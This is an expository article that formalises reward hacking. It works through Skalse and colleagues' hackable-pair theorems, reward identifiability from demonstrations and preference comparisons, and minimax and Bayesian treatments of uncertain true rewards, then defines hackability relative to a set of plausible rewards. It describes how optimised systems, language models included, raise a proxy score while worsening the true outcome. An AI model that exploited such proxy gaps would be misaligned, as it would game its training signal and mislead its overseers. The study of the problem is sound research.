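# Defining reward hackability relative to sets of plausible true rewards

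## Hackability for one proxy and one true reward

Reward hacking occurs when a system that learns by maximizing a numerical score raises the score while worsening the outcome it was meant to track. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The proxy reward is the score that the system maximizes, and the true reward is the one by which people judge the result, whether or not anyone can write it down. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial from rewards. They also apply to language models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning against a reward learned from human judgments.

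Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition compares one proxy with one true reward. Extending it to a set of candidate true rewards first requires understanding how the two-reward case works and why its main theorem is so restrictive.

### Policies, returns and the occupancy measure

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment then moves it to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to each pair of state s and action a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, we can treat the prompt as the state and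 the whole response as the action, so the process ends after one step and a policy gives the probability of each response to each prompt.

The return J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about a third.

Written this way, return seems to depend on the policy in a tangled fashion, since an early action changes which states come later. The tangle disappears if one describes the policy by its visits. Let F(π) be the vector with one entry for each state-action pair, namely the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted by the same γ^t. This vector is the occupancy measure. Every visit to a pair earns the same reward, so one can count the visits first and multiply by the rewards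 afterwards:

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(π)(s, a) = R · F(π)

This is an inner product, so return is linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy's occupancy measure is halfway between those of two other policies, its return is halfway between theirs under every reward function.

The formula can be pictured geometrically. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes how the occupancy measures that policies can achieve in a given environment form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, and how maximizing a reward is a linear program on that polytope. Each policy corresponds to a point in the polytope and each reward to a direction, so ranking policies by return means ranking their points by how far they lie in the reward's direction.

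Policies with memory add no new points to the set of occupancy measures. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, if the model is finite and γ is below 1, every policy whose choices depend on the past has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. Their example has one state and two actions, one that continues and one that ends the episode. With γ = 0.5, a policy that continues exactly twice and then stops has a discounted count of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for continuing and 0.25 for stopping. A memoryless policy that continues with probability 6/7 at every step has the same two counts. Its episodes vary in length, unlike those of the first policy, but both policies have the same expected return under any reward function of states and actions.

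### Hackable pairs

Fix an environment and a set Π of policies. Skalse and colleagues define two rewards R₁ and R₂ as hackable relative to Π if there are policies π and π′ in Π such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a pair can still be unhackable if one reward gives two policies equal returns and the other gives them different returns. When R₁ is the proxy and R₂ the true reward, unhackability means that switching from one policy in Π to another can never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

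A pair of rewards is unhackable on Π if the two are equivalent, meaning they put all the policies in Π in the same order. It is also unhackable if either reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in Π the same return, because that reward never ranks one policy strictly above another. The more interesting question is whether a nontrivial proxy can be simpler than the true reward and still be unhackable.

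Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which rooms to clean in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It has eight deterministic policies, one for each subset of rooms, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1.5, 2), but the designer does not want to bother with small differences and uses the proxy (1, 1, 1). In the last column of the table, the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead of 2.

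| Rooms cleaned | Proxy (1, 1, 1) | True (1, 1.5, 2) | True (1, 1.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The proxy counts the rooms cleaned. When the kitchen is worth 2, cleaning more rooms always gives a higher true return. The best single room earns 2, the worst pair 2.5, the best pair 3.5 and the full house 4.5. The pair of rewards is therefore unhackable over the eight policies. When the kitchen is worth 3, switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5. The rewards are hackable because of this reversal, which is the only one among the 28 pairs of policies.

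Leaving a room out of the reward also makes some proxies hackable and not others. If every room is truly worth 1, the proxy (1, 1, 0), which ignores the kitchen, is unhackable. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are truly worth more. Skalse and colleagues conclude, roughly, that the omitted details together must not outweigh any detail the proxy keeps. They found no simple rule for designers beyond checking that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

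### Why randomized policies leave no room

The safe case in the table depends on the robot never randomizing. If the robot cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, its proxy return is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and its true return, with the kitchen worth 2, is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a lower proxy return, 1, but a higher true return, 2. Allowing randomized policies therefore makes this pair of rewards hackable, although it was unhackable over the original eight policies.

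A set of policies Π contains an open set if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all the policies reachable from it by sufficiently small changes to those probabilities. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues states that, in any environment, if Π contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π. The set of all policies contains an open set, so in every environment a non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable over all policies.

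The proof is short for policies with memory because, for any two policies, this class includes one that flips a coin at the start to choose which of the two to follow throughout. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are non-trivial and unhackable.

1. Some policy π\* maximizes both returns. If none did, a maximizer of J₁ and a maximizer of J₂ would each beat the other by its own reward, and the rewards would be hackable. For the same reason some policy π₀ minimizes both.
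2. Let π_λ be the policy that follows π\* with probability λ and π₀ otherwise. Both of its returns rise in a straight line from the minimum to the maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1.
3. Take any policy π at all. There is exactly one mixing weight α at which J₁(π_α) = J₁(π), and exactly one weight β at which J₂(π_β) = J₂(π).
4. If α were smaller than β, the mixture with a weight halfway between them would have a higher J₁ than π and a lower J₂. That would be a hack. The same goes for α larger than β, so α = β.
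5. Every policy therefore sits at one and the same position on both scales, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues note that the argument does not carry over directly to memoryless policies, because a policy that mixes two others by flipping a coin at the start has to remember the result. In a hallway, mixing "always left" with "always right" means choosing a direction once and keeping to it, whereas averaging their action probabilities means choosing again at every step. A result of Laroche and colleagues extends the argument to the set of all memoryless policies, because it shows that each mixture π_λ has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy, and hence the same return under both rewards.

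For smaller sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument. They show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open region of occupancy measures, so there is a point in the region from which one can move a little in every available direction. Each reward has a flat surface of equal return through that point. If the two surfaces differ, there is a wedge between them where one return is higher than at the point and the other is lower, and some policies in the set fall inside that wedge. Unhackable rewards must therefore share the same surface, and because return is linear in the occupancy measure, agreement within a tiny region determines the ranking everywhere else.

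*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way. It mainly studies agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment, and it defines a mismatch between two models just as Skalse and colleagues define a hackable pair of rewards. The proof is based on how each return changes with small changes to the action probabilities. Unless the two returns increase fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Making that change and its opposite gives two policies that the returns rank in opposite orders. If the directions of fastest increase coincide throughout an open set, they coincide everywhere, and the two returns rank all policies the same way.

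#### A common misquotation

The theorem often appears as "two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant". The abstracts of the 2022 paper and its NeurIPS version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, both contain that sentence almost word for word. This wording omits pairs of equivalent rewards. For example, any non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to a doubled copy of itself, and neither reward is constant.

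A reward function can also be trivial without being constant. Suppose each state s has an arbitrary number Φ(s), and the reward at each step is γ times the expected Φ of the next state, minus the Φ of the current one. These rewards can differ greatly between states, but in the discounted sum over an infinite run the intermediate terms cancel, so every policy gets the same total, minus the average Φ of the starting state. Adding such a reward to another one, which is called potential shaping, doesn't change how any two policies compare. Two reward functions can therefore have very different values and still be equivalent, so comparing them entry by entry is a poor guide to whether the pair is hackable.

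#### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Theorem 1 still applies in full when we exclude policies like the coin-flipping robot, which a competent training method would arguably never produce. Skalse and colleagues considered two such restrictions. The first keeps only policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best, and the second keeps only policies that in every state give one action a probability of at least δ, for some δ below 1. Both sets contain an open set, because we can start from an optimal policy in the first or a deterministic policy in the second, give every action a small positive probability, and still have room to change the probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

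The proxy (1, 1, 1) is still hackable with respect to the true reward (1, 1.5, 2) when the robot can use only policies whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the maximum of 3. Under one such policy, the robot cleans everything 91% of the time and skips the attic the other 9%, for a proxy return of 2.91 and a true return of 4.41. Under another, it cleans everything 94% of the time and skips the kitchen the other 6%, for a proxy return of 2.94 and a true return of 4.38. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, even though both policies are nearly optimal and nearly deterministic.

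The same reasoning applies to the set of all policies within a small distance of some starting policy. Developers try to keep a language model in roughly such a set when they penalize it for drifting too far. This limit may well keep the damage small, but it does not make the pair of rewards unhackable.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem applies only to sets of policies with some volume, and a finite set has none. Finite sets can have non-trivial unhackable proxies, as the table shows for the eight deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 states more generally that, for any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures and any reward R₁, some non-trivial R₂ is unhackable with respect to R₁ and not equivalent to it.

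The proof gradually changes R₁ into its negative, stopping as soon as two policies tie. In the robot example, the reward starts at (1, 1.5, 2) and the value of the kitchen rises. At 2.5, cleaning the kitchen ties with cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, while all other comparisons stay the same. The reward (1, 1.5, 2.5) is therefore unhackable with respect to (1, 1.5, 2) but not equivalent to it. Raising the kitchen's value above 2.5 would reverse the original order of the two tied policies.

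The result is not quite right as originally stated. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, which is that the occupancy measures of the policies must not all lie on a single line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in order along the line, rank them in the reverse order, or tie them all, so any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The simplest such set has just two policies, and it satisfies the condition of the original theorem. The original proof fails where it claims that the gradual change from R₁ to its negative can always avoid trivial rewards. When all the policies lie on one line, the first reward along the way that ties any of them ties them all, and is therefore trivial. If three policies are not in line, the change can avoid the trivial rewards, and the rest of the proof stands. The correction excludes only a degenerate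 case, but that case includes every set of two policies.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the 2022 definition canonical and particularly strict. It proves that its learned reward is not hackable relative to a set of two policies, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and a reference policy. This means that if the optimized policy beats the reference policy on the learned reward, it is not worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The result applies to the end point of training and does not constrain the policies that training passes through on the way.

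Finite policy sets offer debatable reassurance, because Theorem 2 guarantees a proxy that ties some policies but not that this proxy is easy to write down. In a model with two states and two actions that Skalse and colleagues examined by computer, reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies, and any reward that tied three of the policies also tied the fourth. Training also usually produces stochastic policies, including language models, and the finite result does not apply to the continuum of policies between the deterministic ones. For infinite sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example that admits an unhackable simplification and another where the same simplification fails, and they leave the general case open.

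### A strict and symmetric definition

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". A single reversal anywhere in Π, however small, makes a pair of rewards hackable. In the near-optimal example above, the true loss was 0.03 on a return of about 4.4. They chose this standard to avoid assumptions about the path training takes. Training methods often stop at policies that are not optimal, and in earlier experiments the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. A guarantee that covers every pair of policies holds in both cases. They suggest softer versions that ignore reversals below some threshold or weight them by how likely they are to occur in training.

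The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward doesn't change whether the pair is hackable. This is odd, because the notion is meant for cases where only one of the two drives training. A policy with low proxy return and very high true return counts against the proxy as much as one with high proxy return and very low true return, although training on the proxy will hardly ever find the first kind. The paper's example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The paper makes an exception for simple behaviours of this kind, which could appear early in training, lead people to trust the proxy, and then disappear as optimization continues.

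Unhackability is not transitive, which matters once there are more than two rewards. A trivial reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward, yet those other rewards can be hackable with respect to each other. So if a proxy is unhackable with respect to one candidate for the true reward, and that candidate is unhackable with respect to a second, the proxy may still be either hackable or unhackable with respect to the second.

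Training may never hack a hackable pair, because hackability guarantees only that some bad step exists, while unhackability guarantees that no hack will occur. Theorem 1 implies that almost any hand-made proxy should be hackable, yet when Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built and optimized such proxies for a range of environments, hacking appeared in 5 of 9 settings, by Skalse and colleagues' count. All of the theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

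With those reservations, Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are "almost certainly hackable" and cannot be safely optimized. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

### No reward for the second slot

The conclusion assumes that there is a true reward that the learned reward can differ from. In training on human feedback, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices and then optimize the language model against it. This reward model is the proxy in the definition. The definition also requires a true reward, but the data contain only people's choices, which are consistent with many different rewards.

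Suppose a rater compares single rooms for the cleaning robot, and ranks the kitchen above the bedroom and the bedroom above the attic. The true rewards (1, 1.5, 2) and (1, 1.5, 3), which list the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order, both fit these answers. Over the eight deterministic policies, the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable with respect to the first and hackable with respect to the second. If the attic and bedroom stay at 1 and 1.5, any kitchen value above 1.5 fits the answers, but the proxy is hackable only when that value is above 2.5. The definition therefore can't be applied until someone picks a value for the kitchen. In this example, it would be enough to ask whether a clean kitchen is better than a clean attic and bedroom together, as long as all the raters give the same answer.

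## Where a set of plausible true rewards comes from

The rater's ranking of the three rooms doesn't determine the kitchen's exact value. The rater may have a definite value in mind that the comparisons didn't reveal. Or two people may live in the house, and the kitchen is worth 2 to one of them and 3 to the other, with neither mistaken. Both cases produce a set of plausible true rewards, but the set reflects uncertainty about one person's reward in the first case and a difference between two people's rewards in the second.

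### One unknown truth, or several truths

On the unknown-truth reading, exactly one reward in the set is true, and nobody knows which. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) adopts this reading. It defines a single true reward from the designer's preferences over outcomes and models that reward as a random variable because the agent does not know it.

On the several-truths reading, several rewards have a claim to be the standard of judgment, and no single one is the true reward. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), for example, a target population and a protected group each have their own reward, and members of both compare a language model's responses. The aim is a high return for the target population, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, while the protected group's return stays above a set minimum. The two rewards would remain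 distinct even if developers knew both perfectly. The two readings can also apply together, as they do here, because developers know neither reward and have to estimate both.

More feedback can shrink a set of plausible true rewards if the set reflects ignorance, but not if it reflects real disagreement between raters or unrecorded differences in context.

The difference matters most when deciding whether the impossibility theorem for hackable pairs still applies. If there is one true reward but we don't know it, the theorem applies, because our ignorance doesn't change how that reward ranks policies. If there are several true rewards, there is no single reward to compare the proxy with, so we first have to define hackability relative to a set.

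### Feasible sets and harmless ambiguity

Statisticians call an unknown quantity partially identified when even unlimited data leave more than one value possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They modelled a source of feedback as a function that takes a reward and returns the data that reward would produce. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them.

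The rewards that fit the feedback form the feasible set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses this term for any kind of feedback that constrains the true reward. When there are several pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets for each piece. For example, if one answer requires the kitchen to be worth at least as much as the bedroom, and another requires the bedroom to be worth at least as much as the attic, the feasible set contains the rewards that meet both conditions.

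A large feasible set is not necessarily a problem, since its members may all rank policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state exactly when this happens, for rewards R(s, a, s′) that may also depend on the next state s′. In a fixed environment, two rewards order all policies alike if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

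- Potential shaping, as before, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step.
- Redistribution over next states changes the rewards of the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average. Suppose a mopped floor is equally likely to end up dry or wet. Paying 1 for either outcome is the same, on average, as paying 2 for dry and 0 for wet.
- Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a positive number.

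When a language model answers each prompt only once, there is no later state, so potential shaping just adds the same number to the reward of every response to a given prompt. The number can vary by prompt, but every policy receives the same prompts, so it doesn't affect comparisons between policies.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The table gives the main results of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues for unlimited feedback in a fixed environment. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one.

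| Feedback | What it leaves open | Do the remaining rewards order policies alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of all the optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Not in general |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
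| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, rewards of impossible steps, and in some environments other changes that keep the order of values | Not in general |
| Noiseless comparisons of gambles over trajectories | Positive scaling, shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |

#### Demonstrations

Suppose we watch someone clean all three rooms and assume only that no other policy is better. We learn only that each room is worth at least zero. The rewards (1, 1.5, 2) and (1, 1.5, 3) both fit, and so does (0, 0, 0), which makes every policy optimal. We can therefore copy the demonstrator, but we don't know enough to rank the other policies.

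A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who makes none. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so mistakes that lose more value are rarer. With β = 1, a demonstrator with the true reward (1, 1.5, 2) cleans the attic 73% of the time, the bedroom 82% and the kitchen 88%. We can calculate the three rewards from these frequencies.

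This only works if the noise model is right. A feasible set built on a wrong model may not contain the true reward. If the demonstrator sometimes forgets the attic, for example, the same calculation underestimates the attic's value. Skalse and Abate found that even a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they point out that the usual models assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, although behavioural research has found that people often violate both assumptions.

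#### Bradley-Terry comparisons

Most training on human feedback assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write for a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = e^{r(x, y₁)} / (e^{r(x, y₁)} + e^{r(x, y₂)}) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). If the two rewards are equal, the rater picks each response half of the time. A difference of 0.5 gives 62% and a difference of 1.5 gives 82%. So a rater who picks the kitchen over the bedroom in 62% of comparisons values it 0.5 more, and one who picks it in 82% values it 1.5 more. These were the two kitchen values, 2 and 3, that a plain ranking could not separate.

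The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so we cannot infer the constant from the comparisons, but it is harmless for the same reason. If raters compare enough pairs, the model leaves no other ambiguity.

#### Hard preferences

A hard preference is a noiseless judgment of which of two things is better, with no indication of how much better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that hard preferences reveal less about the reward than noisy preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the frequency of mistakes in that model shows how large the difference is.

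The lost information matters once policies randomize. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of either (0, 1.5, 2) or (0, 0.5, 2). Both rewards rank C above B above A, so hard preferences between single responses can't distinguish them. Now compare a policy that always gives B with one that flips a coin between A and C, which earns 1 on average. Always giving B is better under (0, 1.5, 2) and worse under (0, 0.5, 2). A rater could determine which policy is better by comparing the gamble with B directly, so hard preferences over gambles are enough to determine the order of policies. Lazzati and Metelli propose asking for hard preferences between whole policies, for example by showing someone recordings of two drivers and asking who drives better.

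But noisy answers have this advantage only if raters compare each pair repeatedly and their mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. If raters err for other reasons, the frequencies no longer measure the size of the difference, and it may be safer to read the data as hard preferences.

### How harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

#### Comparisons that leave responses uncovered

The favourable results for Bradley-Terry comparisons assume that raters compare everything with everything. Suppose instead that the rater compares only single rooms, but so often that we know the frequencies exactly. From these we can infer that the bedroom is worth 0.5 more than the attic and the kitchen 0.5 more than the bedroom. The rewards (1, 1.5, 2) and (0.2, 0.7, 1.2) both have these differences.

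| | True (1, 1.5, 2) | True (0.2, 0.7, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| kitchen | 2 | 1.2 |

The proxy (1, 1, 1) ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, but (0.2, 0.7, 1.2) ranks them below it. Over the eight deterministic policies, the proxy is therefore hackable with respect to (0.2, 0.7, 1.2), while it is unhackable with respect to (1, 1.5, 2). More comparisons of single rooms would not distinguish these two rewards. Comparing a clean attic with no cleaning would, because the rater would pick the clean attic 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 55% if it is worth 0.2.

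The same thing happens in any reward model that scores a response as a weighted sum of features. Comparisons only provide information about weights that affect the difference in reward between the two responses. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* describes a direction v in the space of weights that doesn't change this difference for any compared pair. Adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, so the feasible set extends along v as far as the model allows. In the room example, v is (1, 1, 1), which raises every room's reward by the same amount.

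Suppose a language model's reward is learned from comparisons in which both responses always contain the same number of citations. The comparisons then don't constrain the weight on citations, so the feasible set includes rewards that favor citations and rewards that penalize them. The fitted reward model still assigns some weight to citations, and training against it can push the language model towards responses that no rater judged. Liu and colleagues give this kind of exploitation as a reason for the penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy. The penalty discourages the model from moving into the region the comparisons don't cover, but it doesn't help identify the reward there.

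#### A change of environment

Redistributing reward over next states is harmless only while the probabilities of those states stay the same. The mopped floor in the earlier example dries half of the time in training. If the reward is 1 + d for a dry floor and 1 − d for a wet one, mopping earns 1 on average for every value of d. In a better-ventilated house, where the floor dries 90% of the time, mopping earns 0.9(1 + d) + 0.1(1 − d) = 1 + 0.8d on average, which is 1.8 when d = 1 and −7 when d = −10. Training data that reveal only the average reward of mopping are therefore consistent with any average reward in the new house.

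Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in general that wherever transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, redistribution can give each action any expected reward in deployment without changing its expected reward in training. The problem affects every data source computed from the values of actions, including optimal and Boltzmann demonstrations. It does not affect comparisons of trajectories in the same way, because a rater who sees the trajectory also sees whether the floor dried. It also disappears if the true reward depends only on the state and action, as in the usual definition of a hackable pair, but that is an assumption about what people value, and we cannot confirm it from the data.

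A language model that gives only one response has no next state, so redistribution does not arise. The number added for each prompt also stays harmless under a new mix of prompts, since all policies still face the same prompts. The risk in a new setting comes from prompts and responses that the comparisons never covered.

### Measuring the cost of the ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use an all-or-nothing test. Feedback is good enough for a purpose if and only if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli replace the test with a number. They describe a problem by its feedback, which determines the feasible set, and its application, which consists of the available choices x and a loss L(r, x) that measures how bad x would be if r were the true reward. When the task is to choose a policy, the loss is the regret, which is the best possible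 return under r minus the chosen policy's return.

Their rule is minimax: choose the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application:

uninformativeness = min over x of (max over feasible r of L(r, x)).

The number depends on the application, so the same data can be enough to copy a demonstrator but useless for ranking policies in a new environment. On the several-truths reading, it instead means the smallest regret that the worst-served claimant has to accept. The rule also differs from maximin training, which maximizes worst-case return instead of minimizing worst-case regret.

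#### Two rewards and three responses

Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions, which we can treat as three responses to one prompt. The feasible set contains just two rewards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The usual method is to pick one feasible reward and optimize it. If that reward is r₁, the policy always gives A, which loses nothing if r₁ is true and 1 if r₂ is true. Always giving C loses 0.5 in either case, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. If a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its losses are 1 − a − 0.5c under r₁ and 1 − b − 0.5c under r₂. These add up to 2 − (a + b + c) = 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The uninformativeness is therefore 0.5.

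Now suppose we have to hand over a reward for someone else to optimize, rather than a policy. A reward that makes C the only best response, such as (0, 0, 1), guarantees a loss of 0.5. This reward is outside the feasible set, so we know it is not the true reward. Optimizing r₁ or r₂ leads to A or B. Averaging them does not help, because any average gives at least one of A and B a reward of 0.5 or more, so C is never the only best response. The best robust reward can lie outside the feasible set because optimization picks the response with the highest reward, and a good compromise may not be the highest-scoring response under any reward that fits the data.

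#### Small disagreements and large sets

In another of their examples, r₁ is (1, 0, 0) and r₂ is (1 − Δ, 1, 0) for some small Δ. The two rewards disagree about the best response, so they form a hackable pair and fail the all-or-nothing test. But always giving A loses at most Δ. Lazzati and Metelli give Δ as the uninformativeness, though a mixture does slightly better. Giving A with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and B otherwise loses Δ/(1 + Δ) under both rewards, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. For Δ = 0.1, the policy gives A 91% of the time and loses about 0.09. The equal mixture of A and B that they suggest would lose 0.5 if r₁ were true.

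A very large feasible set can also lead to no loss. If the feedback establishes only that some policy π₁ is optimal, all rewards that make π₁ optimal are feasible, including the trivial reward, under which every policy is optimal. A method that selects the trivial reward may therefore produce any policy, including one with a large loss. Choosing a reward under which π₁ is the only optimal policy brings the loss to zero.

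Lazzati and Metelli also built an algorithm that estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. In their simulation, a person assigns values to three objects along a road, and the algorithm receives six pieces of feedback: one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories. Over the feasible set, the difference in return between the two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The minimax estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Even after six pieces of feedback, each policy was better under some of the plausible rewards.

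These guarantees hold only if the true reward is in the feasible set. One can always reduce the uninformativeness by assuming more about the person who gave the feedback, for instance that a demonstrator is optimal rather than nearly optimal. This shrinks the set but makes it more likely that the true reward lies outside it, a risk that the uninformativeness does not measure.

### The written reward as evidence

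Minimax treats every feasible reward alike, however far-fetched. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead calculate how probable each one is, using a proxy that a designer has written by hand. They treat the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

The central assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. In symbols, the probability that a designer with the true reward r\* writes a proxy r̃ is

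P(r̃ | r\*) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training of an agent that follows r̃),

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a posterior, a probability distribution over possible true rewards given the proxy: the prior probability of each candidate multiplied by the probability that it would have led to this proxy.

Suppose a robot crosses terrain made of dirt and grass, and the designer can write "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass" as the proxy. The true reward is either 1 for dirt and 0 for grass or the reverse, with equal prior probability. With β = 2, a designer whose true reward favors dirt writes "prefer dirt" with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. After reading "prefer dirt", we give the reward that favors dirt a probability of 0.88. Now let each candidate also include a reward for lava, either −10 or +10 with equal prior probability. Training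 includes no lava, so this value cannot affect which proxy the designer writes. The posterior is 0.44 for each of the two rewards that favor dirt and 0.06 for each of the two that favor grass, so the two lava values remain equally likely.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world of this kind. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. Agents that took the proxy literally often drove through the lava, while agents that used the posterior and planned cautiously mostly avoided it. In another test, the readings from two sensors matched in training but conflicted on some new cells. The literal agent relied on the sensor named in the proxy, whereas the cautious agent headed for a target where the two readings matched.

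Maximizing expected return over the posterior is the same as maximizing the return of the average reward, so it doesn't make an agent cautious. In the example above, −10 and +10 cancel and lava counts as neutral. The agents in the experiment instead planned for the worst of several rewards drawn from the posterior. Adding a constant to one of these rewards doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it can change which reward counts as the worst, and so what the agent chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to fix a common reference point for all the rewards, and performance differed substantially between the options they tried. Their agent is also wary of everything unfamiliar, and would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava.

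Later work extended the method to other evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the posterior combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. A proxy written for one environment can provide information about features missing from another. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) computes a posterior over a language model's plausible rewards, using Bradley-Terry comparisons and a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight. It uses the posterior's spread to measure how much uncertainty about the reward remains given the data.

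That posterior is the same as the prior along any direction that the comparisons do not cover, such as the citation weight. More data of the same kind will not change it, so a probability for "citations are bad" comes from the modeller's starting assumption, not from the raters. All these methods also assume one true reward. If two groups had different rewards, a weight of 0.88 on one group's reward would be a decision about how much that reward should count, not the probability that the group is right.

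## Hackable for some, for every, or for all plausible rewards at once

We can compare a proxy with a set of plausible true rewards without assigning those rewards weights or probabilities. Each reward either forms a hackable pair with the proxy or does not, and we then combine these yes-or-no answers. The result depends on whether the same pair of policies has to demonstrate hacking for every reward in the set.

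### Three definitions

Let Π be a set of policies in a fixed environment, U a set of plausible true rewards, and P a proxy reward. A switch from one policy in Π to another is a hack against a reward R if it raises the return under P and lowers the return under R.

- P is **hackable for some member** if at least one R in U has a switch within Π that is a hack against it. Otherwise P is **unhackable for all members**.
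- P is **hackable for every member** if each R in U has a switch within Π that is a hack against it. Different members may have different switches.
- P is **unanimously hackable** if one and the same switch within Π is a hack against every R in U.

A unanimously hackable proxy is hackable for every member of U, and a proxy hackable for every member is hackable for some member. If U contains just one reward, all three definitions reduce to the ordinary definition of a hackable pair.

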